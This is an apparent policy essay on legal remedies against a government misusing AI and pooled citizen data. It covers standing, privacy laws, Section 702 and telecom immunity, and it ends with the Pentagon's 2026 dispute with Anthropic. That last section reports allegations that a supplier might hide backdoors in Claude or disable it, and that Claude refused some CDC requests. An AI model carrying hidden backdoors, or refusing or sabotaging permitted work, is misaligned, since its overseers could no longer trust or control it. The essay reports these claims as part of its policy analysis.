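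Congress could pass the independent counsel law again, since *Morrison* is still formally binding, but today's Court would probably side with Scalia's dissent. In 2024 it described decisions about prosecution as belonging exclusively to the executive, and its 2026 ruling on firing agency heads suggests the same view. A weaker version of the law has a better chance. It would let the president dismiss the counsel, but the evidence would then go automatically to congressional committees and, if it suggested a state crime, to state prosecutors.

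### Who else can act

Several other methods avoid the Justice Department at least in part.

| Method | Who acts | Against whom | Remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private right of action | Person harmed | Whoever the statute names | Damages, order to stop | Proving harm |
| Whistleblower suit on the government's behalf | Insider | Contractor | Triple damages, shared with the insider | Government can end the case |
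| Suit by a state attorney general | State | Agency or company | Order to stop, penalties on companies | State must show its own injury |
| State prosecution | State or local prosecutor | Federal officer | Fine or prison | Immunity for authorized federal work |
| State law allowing suits | Person harmed | Federal officer | Damages | Same immunity |
| Suit against a contractor | Person harmed | Company | Damages | Secrecy, government authorization |
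| Spending ban | Congress, then anyone the spending harms | Agency | Order to stop | Often nobody can sue |
| Exclusion of evidence | Person facing a case | Prosecutor or agency | Evidence becomes unusable | No help without a case |
| Report to Congress | Employee | Agency | Hearings, publicity | Retaliation, secrecy rules |

Private rights of action work best when the statute sets minimum damages, because victims of surveillance can seldom prove a financial loss. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), federal agencies had unlawfully shared a pilot's HIV status. He claimed only emotional distress, and the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act did not allow damages for it. The 1978 wiretapping law avoids this problem by setting minimum damages of $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more.

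The False Claims Act of 1863 lets an insider sue a contractor that cheats the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. An engineer could use it if an AI company falsely certified that its software did not track protesters. But if officials knew about the tracking and paid anyway, the company can argue that its false statement did not affect the decision to pay. This is a serious weakness when the customer is a hostile executive. The Justice Department can also have these cases dismissed. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled such suits unconstitutional, reasoning that the insider exercises executive power without being properly appointed. The government appealed, and the law's supporters point out that the First Congress passed similar laws.

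State attorneys general can sue federal agencies when a policy costs their state money or interferes with its laws. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more people. Courts are more willing to stop an agency from breaking the law than to order it to punish someone else. Congress can widen the states' role, as it did when it let them enforce the federal children's online privacy law against companies.

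A state can also prosecute a federal officer under its own criminal law, and the president cannot pardon the offence. The officer can move the case to federal court and claim immunity under a doctrine that began with *In re Neagle* (1890). California had arrested a deputy US marshal for killing a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice. The Court freed the deputy because federal law authorized him to protect the justice and he had done only what was necessary and proper. An FBI sniper who killed an unarmed woman at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992 had a weaker claim. In 2001 an appeals court ruled six to five that Idaho could try him for manslaughter, but a newly elected county prosecutor dropped the case.

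The immunity serves a good purpose by protecting federal officers who enforce unpopular rulings, such as those on civil rights. In 1962 a Mississippi grand jury indicted the chief US marshal after he escorted the first known Black student into the state's university, and a federal court threw out the charges. Letting local prosecutors freely charge federal officers would risk more such indictments, but a statute could reduce that risk by listing the uses of AI that no federal officer may claim as authorized.

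In December 2025, Illinois allowed people to sue anyone who knowingly violates their constitutional rights while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. The Justice Department sued to block the law that month. Federal law shields federal employees from most claims under state law but exempts suits over constitutional violations, and the state's supporters rely on that exemption. A law like this would not cover AI surveillance unless a legislature extended it beyond immigration.

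Contractors have less protection from lawsuits than officials do. In 2024, after 16 years of litigation, a jury awarded $42 million to three former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq who had sued a company that supplied interrogators. But a company that follows valid government instructions usually has a defense, and Congress can protect companies from lawsuits afterwards, as it did for telephone companies in 2008.

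Ordinary people can sometimes enforce a spending ban in court. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) an appeals court held that defendants who had followed those state laws could use the ban to stop their prosecutions. A ban on funding AI that tracks lawful protesters could similarly give a prosecuted protester a defense. It would do less to protect people who are not prosecuted. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided commit a crime, but there is no known prosecution for it.

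Excluding unlawfully gathered evidence requires no outside enforcer except a judge. But the constitutional rule often lets officials use such evidence outside criminal trials. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Supreme Court let the IRS use gambling records that police had seized under a defective warrant. Congress wrote a stricter rule for unlawfully wiretapped calls, which neither courts nor agencies may use as evidence. It could do the same for the results of unlawful AI searches. Investigators might still use such a search to find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence, and without a log of searches, no one could tell that the case began there.

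### What stops these suits

To have standing, a plaintiff needs a personal injury, and complaining that the government is breaking the law is not enough. The D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected a suit on that ground, quoting the leading precedent, under which "a generally available grievance about government" does not qualify. Personal injury can be hard to prove when surveillance is secret. Less than four months before Edward Snowden's leaks began, the Court ruled five to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that lawyers and journalists challenging a wiretapping programme could not show it had reached them.

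Congress can make an injury easier to prove, but it cannot let people sue without one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Court held that the label had harmed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses, so only they could claim damages for it. By the same reasoning, someone whose name sat unused on an AI watch list might have no case.

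The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. It dates from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Air Force refused to give widows the report on the plane crash that killed their husbands. When the report became public decades later, it mostly described poor maintenance. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the 1978 wiretapping law had not displaced the privilege. Congress could require judges to examine the evidence in private and give plaintiffs a summary, as it already does in some criminal cases.

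Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue the government for money unless Congress has clearly allowed it. An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, learned that it was under surveillance when officials accidentally gave it a classified document. Two of its lawyers won about $20,000 each, but an appeals court overturned the awards in 2012 because the wiretapping law did not clearly allow damages against the United States. Suits that ask only for a court order to stop the government's conduct are easier because Congress generally allows them.

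Suing a federal official personally for violating the Constitution has become nearly impossible. Congress has let people sue state and local officials for such violations since 1871, but it has never passed an equivalent law for federal officials. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed some claims against federal officials without a statute, then spent decades narrowing them. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper said that a Border Patrol agent had assaulted him and, after he complained, prompted the IRS to audit him. The justices unanimously refused to allow damages for the retaliation and said that Congress is better placed to create such a remedy. A single sentence in a statute could fix this problem, if Congress could pass it.

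### Congressional demands and the order to contractors

An employee doesn't need legal standing to sue in order to report misuse to Congress. Federal law protects employees of most contractors from retaliation for such reports, but not employees of contractors that work for the intelligence agencies, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). Intelligence staff can complain through an inspector general, but the executive can obstruct this process. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting intelligence director withheld it from Congress for weeks, until public pressure forced its release.

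In October 2025 Hegseth also restricted the Pentagon's official contact with Congress, requiring approval for nearly all of it. Troops may still ask their representatives for help, and they keep their whistleblower protections, according to Winkie's *Hegseth clamps down on military communications with Congress*.

Committees can also demand information themselves. If a witness defies a subpoena, the chamber can refer him for criminal contempt, but a federal prosecutor decides whether to charge him. In 2012 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Attorney General Eric Holder. A committee can sue instead, but the case against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, took two years. Each chamber can also detain a witness, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

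Companies may be easier to question than officials. An AI supplier may have the prompts an agency sent, the changes it asked for and the emails in which officials explained what they wanted. But on 20 November 2026, six weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). The order requires contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential.

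Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey the order, or barring them from future work. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that the order applies to tens of thousands of businesses. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), it covers requests that were already pending, doesn't distinguish a staff member's informal question from a subpoena, and sets no limit on how long officials may take to review documents. Four days before the order, the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before their employees agreed to testify.

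The administration says agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it cannot be kept confidential, and that some lawmakers have been harassing companies. Presidents of both parties have invoked executive privilege, and a company could hold material that it covers. But the order lets the White House decide what is privileged before any judge has seen the material. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She also warned that whistleblower law does not protect a company that loses its contract for answering Congress.

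The order will probably deter companies even if courts eventually strike it down. A company could lose its contracts immediately for defying the White House, but only the president's own prosecutors could charge it with contempt for defying a committee. Congress could correct this imbalance by forbidding agencies to spend money on punishing contractors for answering a committee. A similar rule already bars paying the salary of anyone who stops federal employees from communicating with Congress.

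### An example: ranking opponents for tax audits

Suppose White House aides secretly give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a list of 2,000 donors, journalists and lawyers who oppose the president. An AI system ranks them by how likely an audit is to find a mistake, and auditors receive the top 300 names without explanation. Many of the audits find real errors, so those audits look justified.

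Since 1998, it has been a federal crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular person. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general, but if the request went directly to software, there might be no employee to report it. The law also exempts the attorney general, and the Justice Department would have to prosecute any violations.

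The 300 people would learn that the IRS was auditing them, but not why, and the other 1,700 would learn nothing. A freedom of information request would probably fail, because the IRS is allowed to keep secret how it selects returns. A political party might notice a pattern if it asked its supporters whether they had been audited. If the IRS normally audits four in every thousand people like them, but 60 of the party's 1,000 largest donors receive audit letters, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The IRS would answer that rich people have complicated taxes, so the party would have to compare its donors with equally rich people who gave to the other side.

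A real case gives an idea of the timing. From 2010, IRS staff picked out applications for tax-exempt status using words such as "Tea Party", the name of a conservative movement. The public learned of this in May 2013, shortly before an inspector general reported on it. The Justice Department closed its investigation without charges in 2015, and the IRS apologised in a settlement in 2017. A later review found that staff had also flagged some left-leaning names. On the same timetable, a ranking that began in January 2027 would become public in 2030, after the next presidential election, and the lawsuits would end around 2034.

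An audited person would have the best case. Taxpayers usually cannot sue to stop the IRS from assessing or collecting a tax, but they can resist a summons for their records. Under *United States v. Clarke* (2014), a taxpayer who can point to specific facts suggesting bad faith may question the responsible officials, and the party's figures might be enough. If officials inspected a return for an improper purpose, the taxpayer can also claim $1,000 per inspection from the government, within two years of discovering it. People who were only ranked might lack standing. A claim against the aides personally would probably fail under *Egbert*, which involved an allegedly retaliatory audit.

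An IRS employee who saw the list could take it to the congressional tax committees, since the law lets staff show them confidential returns as evidence of misconduct. The committees can also demand returns, though the House waited more than three years for Trump's. If the AI supplier held the records, the November order would require the supplier to notify the White House before answering the committees. The order does not cover a judge's demand for the same records, so a taxpayer who sued might get them sooner than Congress.

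A court could refuse to enforce the summonses, forbid further use of the ranking and order the IRS to preserve the list. Damages would matter less, because at $1,000 each, all 2,000 people would receive a total of $2 million, paid by the Treasury. A better statute would give the IRS a year to notify everyone it ranked, and would start the time limit for suing on the day each person received the notice.

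If officials ignored the court, the judge could fine them daily until they complied, and the president probably could not pardon those fines. He could, however, pardon a conviction for criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Judges rely on the US marshals to detain people, and the marshals answer to the attorney general.

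## Laws against pooling citizens' data

White House aides who wanted the IRS to audit 2,000 opponents would first have to identify them. Larger campaign donations are public, but the names of people who volunteer, march or quietly sympathise would have to come from elsewhere, probably from the combined records of several agencies and companies. Since 1974, Congress has passed laws meant to keep federal agencies' records separate. The Trump administration combined many of these records anyway in 2025 and 2026, and the resulting lawsuits are the best test so far of those laws.

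### From records to a list of names

To pool citizens' data, software first compares Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses to establish that, for example, a taxpayer, a hospital patient and a petition signer are the same woman. Her linked records form a profile that might show her employer, debts, illnesses and relatives and, if a company has sold her phone's location history, where she sleeps. An analyst can rank a million of these profiles by any criteria, such as whether someone both donated to the opposition and made a mistake on a tax return. Officials can then target the people at the top with audits, deportation cases, refused permits or private threats.

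The government can sometimes target a person using a single database, without pooling data. Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve began when Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, referred her to prosecutors over her mortgage documents. In Common Dreams' *'Resounding Defeat for Opponents of Privacy'* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says the Government Accountability Office was investigating Pulte for misusing government records against Trump's perceived enemies. Pulte was also acting director of national intelligence for part of mid-2026.

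Governments have been able to join tables of names and numbers for decades. But much of their information is in case notes, interview transcripts, emails and scanned letters, which people had to read. If a clerk needs half an hour per file, a million files take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working for a year. If a language model can read a file for one cent, the same job costs $10,000 and needs a handful of officials. These numbers are invented, but the model would still be far cheaper if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The number of staff would no longer limit how many people a government can watch. The model would make mistakes, but a leader who wants to frighten people can tolerate misidentifying some of them.

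### What the law forbids, and where it gives way

In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced the Privacy Act of 1974 to officials' proposal in the 1960s for a computerized data center that would combine agencies' records on each person. Public outcry over the proposal led to hearings and eventually to the act, which forbids an agency to disclose a person's records, even to another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies.

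Two exceptions weaken the law most. Under the "need to know" exception, an agency may show records to its own employees who need them for their work, so it can give an outsider access by hiring or borrowing that person. Under the "routine use" exception, it may disclose records for a purpose "compatible" with the one for which it collected them. The agency writes its own list of routine uses, and need only publish the list and take comments for 30 days. Courts can reject a plainly incompatible use, but only if somebody sues.

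The act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, and only records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. If officials asked a model to search free text for "people who organised the march", the act might not apply until they looked up one of the names.

Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Agencies that compare databases to check benefit claims, for example, must sign a written agreement, and must verify a match and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off payments. These rules mostly cover benefits and the government's own staff, so they would not clearly apply to a ranking of protesters. The 1988 act also contains a clause stating that it does not authorise a "national data bank", but the clause does not ban one.

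Tax and census records have stronger protection. Since 1976, investigators of ordinary crimes have needed a judge's order to see what a taxpayer told the IRS, but the head of an agency can get a name and address with a written request. The strictest confidentiality rule in US law protects census answers, which may be used only for statistics and which even a court cannot demand. During the Second World War, however, a frightened Congress sided with the executive and suspended that protection, and the Census Bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans.

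### The test of 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 Trump issued an executive order against "information silos". It directed agency heads to give full access to unclassified records to officials whom he or they designated, to let agencies share and combine data, and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act, but it can change how agencies interpret the Act's exceptions.

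The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump created on his first day back, was already seeking access to agency systems. At the Social Security Administration, which holds bank details, medical histories and tax information on nearly everyone in the country, career officials resisted and some resigned. A new acting head then gave DOGE access. Two unions and a retirees' group with a combined seven million members sued, and Judge Ellen Hollander blocked the access. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her order while the government appealed. Its unsigned ruling, quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court*, let the agency give its DOGE team the records "in order for those members to do their work". The Court did not decide whether the access was legal.

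In January 2026 the government admitted that it had given Hollander inaccurate information. DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised outside server and may have agreed to share it with a political group that wanted to "overturn election results in certain States".

In April, the full Fourth Circuit held in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) that the plaintiffs probably had standing, because unauthorised access to private records is itself a harm. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a patient's journal after a psychiatrist hands it over. The precedent is valuable because plaintiffs need not show that anyone misused their data. But the court also cancelled Hollander's order. Three judges, including Heytens, reasoned that damages or an order to delete the data might repair the harm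 later, while six others relied mainly on the Supreme Court's intervention.

The point about damages is weak because, since *FAA v. Cooper*, people who sue under the Privacy Act have had to prove a financial loss to win damages, and few of the seven million could. Deleting the data later would also work only if the government knew where every copy went.

The case continues in Hollander's court. She allowed the plaintiffs to investigate what DOGE had done. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander (2026) refused on 26 June to withdraw her permission. If courts accepted the government's argument, an agency could escape review by disbanding a team that had already copied the data it wanted.

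Plaintiffs elsewhere have had mixed results. The Fourth Circuit also removed a block on DOGE's access at the Treasury, the Education Department and the federal personnel office. At the health department, DOGE affiliates saw clinical information about Medicare patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, and Judge John Bates said he would order the government to reveal more. The title suggests that much of that case depends on who employed the affiliates.

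The IRS agreed in April 2025 to help immigration officers find people. The officers asked about some 1.28 million names, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses. In November a judge suspended the practice, finding that the IRS had probably broken tax confidentiality law, partly because many requests lacked details that the law requires. In a separate case the following February, an appeals court refused to block the agreement itself. The protection for tax data may therefore depend on whether officials complete their requests properly.

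### The citizenship database

The government's clearest defeat was over SAVE, a system agencies had long used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to give states a way to verify voters' citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security then linked SAVE to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States, and let states search in bulk. It did not publish the notice required by the Privacy Act until October, five months after the expanded system opened and a month after the League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC sued.

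States ran their voter rolls through the system and cancelled the registrations of some citizens it had wrongly flagged. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan vacated the expansion. She found that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had known it broke the law.

The department had meanwhile settled a Florida lawsuit by committing to the expanded system, and it argued that it could not obey both courts. EPIC reports that Sooknanan rejected this argument because the department had signed the settlement while her case was pending. A hostile executive could do the same deliberately by settling with a friendly state and then citing the settlement against an unfavourable ruling.

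A divided appeals court refused on 4 September to revive the database but sped up the appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. Four days later the government asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The League of Women Voters did better than the unions in the Social Security case partly because it could name citizens who had lost their registrations.

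### Data the government buys

Agencies can also buy data that they may not collect themselves. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover similar data that anyone can buy. Common Dreams' *Thomson Reuters Slammed for Deal That Gives ICE Access to Private Profiles* describes a plan to pay Thomson Reuters, a data broker, $125 million for records that immigration officers would use partly to investigate voter fraud. A procurement document mentions "continuous monitoring" of millions of people and organisations. Thomson Reuters replies that the database contains nothing that traditionally needs a warrant. That may be true of each record, but it does not address the objection to combining them. The public often does not learn of such purchases, and Sherman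 (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, although the Biden administration opposed it. In a letter quoted by TechYes, sheriffs had threatened to "keep score" of members who backed an earlier version. The Senate never voted on the bill.

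Republican Warren Davidson tried again on 14 April 2026 with an amendment to a surveillance bill (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, 2026). The House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may vote on, allowed none. Bastion Daily (2026), an unsigned news site, cites a report that Davidson had the votes to win.

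The House Appropriations Committee approved a narrower ban in May. According to Diario Libre's *Espaillat impulsa medida para limitar compra de datos personales por agencias federales* (2026), it would stop the FBI, the drug and firearms agencies and the US marshals from spending money on such data. It does not cover the immigration service, and a spending ban normally lasts only a year.

### The fight over Section 702

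Davidson had chosen a bill to renew Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 to the wiretapping law of 1978. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. These include messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search them for a particular American without asking a judge. Reformers want to require a warrant for such searches. The House had rejected a warrant requirement in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

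| 2026 | Chamber | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | House | Five-year renewal with small reforms | 200–220 |
| Mid-April | House | Procedural step towards an 18-month renewal without reforms | 197–228 |
| 29 April | House | Three-year renewal without a warrant rule | 235–191 |
| 30 April | House | Six-week extension, which became law | 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate | Taking up the three-year bill | 47–52 |
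| 11 June | House | Three-week extension, which needed two thirds | 198–218 |

Republican rebels defeated the April versions (Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*). Speaker Mike Johnson then won a majority by adding an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which Senate leader John Thune had already ruled out (Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026)). Even so, 22 Republicans voted no and the bill needed its 42 Democratic votes (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). In June, seven Republican senators joined nearly all the Democrats to stop it.

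Goitein, who wants renewal to include a warrant rule, said that some senators switched in the June vote only because Trump was putting Pulte in charge of the intelligence agencies. The campaigner Sean Vitka of Demand Progress therefore overstated the case in claiming the vote as proof that renewal needs such a rule.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after reformers won the vote against extending it, but very little changed. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that the court supervising the programme had approved another year of collection in March, and that this approval outlasts the statute. The government therefore had nine months after the lapse to find a way round it. The director of national intelligence has testified that the lapse caused no substantial fall in collection.

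The same court's March opinion, still secret, exposed a problem that AI will make worse. Analysts had been filtering a large set of results down to one American's messages without the approval and records that a 2024 law requires for a search. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court treated the filtering as a search of that person and ordered changes. The government missed the legal deadline of 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary. An analyst could ask an AI model to summarise a thousand intercepted conversations and learn a great deal about one American without typing a name. A law on search logs would therefore have to cover what the software reads as well as what the analyst asks.

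### Why the coalition keeps falling short

The coalition against warrantless searches ranges from the American Civil Liberties Union to conservative Republicans such as Rand Paul and Mike Lee. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups made the political insurance argument in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that "no member of Congress knows who will occupy the White House" in years to come. The groups also warned in the letter, quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, that AI makes it cheaper than ever to compile and analyse Americans' data.

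The coalition has been large enough to block bills but has never enacted its own. House leaders of either party can keep an amendment from a vote. Presidents also tend to lose interest in limits on their office once they win it. Trump and Kash Patel, now the FBI director, called for major changes to Section 702 during the 2024 campaign, then pressed for renewal once in office (Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also value the programme. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee from January, wants to renew it before his own party takes over, because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards.

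In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law, and supporters hoped to attach it to the unfinished defense bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta 2026) describes this as an attempt to act before the new majority takes control. Trump, however, has said he opposes renewal without his elections bill.

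If nothing passes, the court's approval of the programme expires on 17 March 2027, and the government will need a Democratic-controlled Congress to reauthorise it. That would give reformers their strongest position in years. Trump would still have to sign the bill, but a veto would leave him without the programme, so a deadlock would, unusually, hurt the executive more than Congress.

### The case for joining records

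Keeping records separate makes it harder to prevent improper payments and to get benefits to people who qualify. The GAO put the federal government's improper payments at about $162 billion in fiscal 2024, and some of them went to people who had died or did not qualify. The Treasury said in January 2025 that access to Social Security's full list of deaths had saved or recovered $31 million in five months. Shared records also let schools enrol poor children for free meals by checking food-aid lists, so their parents don't have to apply.

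These uses don't require a full file on each person. To stop a pension payment, the Treasury only needs to know whether the recipient is alive, and a system could answer yes or no without handing over a file. Estonia keeps its government databases separate and lets agencies query one another over a shared network that records each request. For much of their data, citizens can look up which officials have viewed it. The Austrian government gives each person a different encrypted identifier in each area of government, so a health file and a tax file share no number. Whoever controls the master register can still link the files, which is a reason to keep it out of the president's control.

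A purpose limit, which allows officials to use data only for the reason they collected it, can prevent pooling by law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this idea furthest in a 2023 ruling on police software that searches across separate databases. It held that combining records the police already have lawfully can be a new intrusion that needs its own justification. The court struck down Hamburg's law and told the state of Hesse to rewrite its own. US law has no equivalent principle, and an American court would probably look for such a limit in a statute.

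Systems that keep data separate are slower, and they can hide fraud that only appears when someone compares many records. A reasonable compromise would let a separate unit compare records without names and require a judge's approval to identify anyone. This safeguard would help little if the president could dismiss the head of the unit, but several people would still have to break the law to misuse the unit.

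### Whether merged data can be separated again

A court can order officials to destroy unlawful copies, and the Fourth Circuit noted that such an order could cover work derived from them. Agencies have also deleted data voluntarily. In 2018 the National Security Agency announced that it was erasing three years of phone records after finding that it had received some that it had no authority to collect.

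Separation is much harder when the agency is unwilling. Nobody outside the agency can be sure that it has deleted every copy, and the Social Security case shows that even the government's lawyers may not know where the data went. Separation also cannot undo some effects of pooling. Vacating the SAVE expansion did not by itself restore any citizen to a state's voter roll. A list of names drawn up from merged records remains just as usable after the records are deleted, and a model trained on them may keep some of what they contained. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, including a photo app's facial recognition software in 2021. No agency has comparable power over the rest of the government, and the president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

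Deleting a merged database would not prevent a second merger as long as the original databases exist and both contain Social Security numbers. The Department of Homeland Security opened the expanded SAVE system a week after signing its agreement with the Social Security Administration, and the plaintiffs needed thirteen months to get a court to set it aside. Congress could deny money for any new link between two agencies' databases until a judge had approved its purpose, and end each approval after a year. Officials who wanted a link would then have to go to court first, and delay would hurt them instead of the plaintiffs.

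## Legal duties on AI developers to refuse unlawful government uses

An agency that wants to search merged records for a president's critics needs a capable AI model, and private companies build nearly all the strongest ones in the United States. Congress could therefore limit such searches partly by requiring or allowing these companies to refuse. Telephone and internet companies have worked under similar rules for decades. AI developers have no equivalent, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded one of them, Anthropic, after it refused to permit two uses of its models.

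### What the law requires of telephone companies

From 1945 to 1975 the main US telegraph companies gave the government copies of most telegrams leaving the country, without a warrant. After the Church Committee exposed this, Congress passed a wiretapping law in 1978 that tightened the rules. A phone company may now help officials listen to a call only if it has a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or another official named in the statute. The certification must state that the law requires no warrant, that officials have met every legal requirement, and that they need the company's help.

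The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts how companies hand over stored messages and customer records, with exceptions such as emergencies that threaten someone's life. Customers can sue a company that breaks this law or the federal Wiretap Act, and for unlawful wiretapping a court can award $10,000 without proof of loss. A company that relied in good faith on a court order has a complete defense, and a valid certification also protects it. The company therefore has to check only that it has the right document, not whether the surveillance is lawful.

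After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration asked phone companies to help with its secret surveillance programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the companies had regularly received letters saying that the president had authorized the programme and the attorney general considered it lawful. One letter, covering less than 60 days, instead said that the White House counsel considered it lawful, though the counsel is not among the officials the statute names. The letter apparently dated from 2004, when senior Justice Department officials refused to approve the programme. The companies apparently kept cooperating.

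USA Today reported in 2006 that one company, Qwest, had declined to hand over call records without a court's approval. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had withheld contracts as punishment. He was defending himself against insider trading charges at the time. A jury convicted him, and no court established whether his claim about the contracts was true.

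Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies that had allegedly cooperated. A former AT&T technician supplied documents about a secret room in San Francisco where, he said, the company copied internet traffic for the National Security Agency. In 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the leading case, writing that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal.

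Congress ended the lawsuits in July 2008, by 293 votes to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. The new law required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had not helped, or that it had acted on a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorized by the president. Letters that may not have met the 1978 requirements thus became enough to protect the companies years later. The law also barred states from investigating what the companies had done.

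The 1978 law already protected companies with a proper certification, so immunity mattered mainly to those that lacked one or could not reveal it. Supporters of immunity argued, fairly, that the companies had trusted official assurances in an emergency and that secrecy kept them from defending themselves in court. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Congress cannot reopen a case after a final judgment, so customers' claims are safer if courts decide them quickly.

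### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

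That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

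At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes.

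The Pentagon's official reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He and the government's lawyers argued that:

- Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law did, which would give a private company a veto over operations.
- In December 2025 the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either limit.
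- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and the company had aired the dispute in the press during negotiations, so the department could no longer trust it.
- AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so a supplier that disapproved of an operation might disable Claude, or hide biases or backdoors in it.
- Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and a refusal during combat could cost lives.

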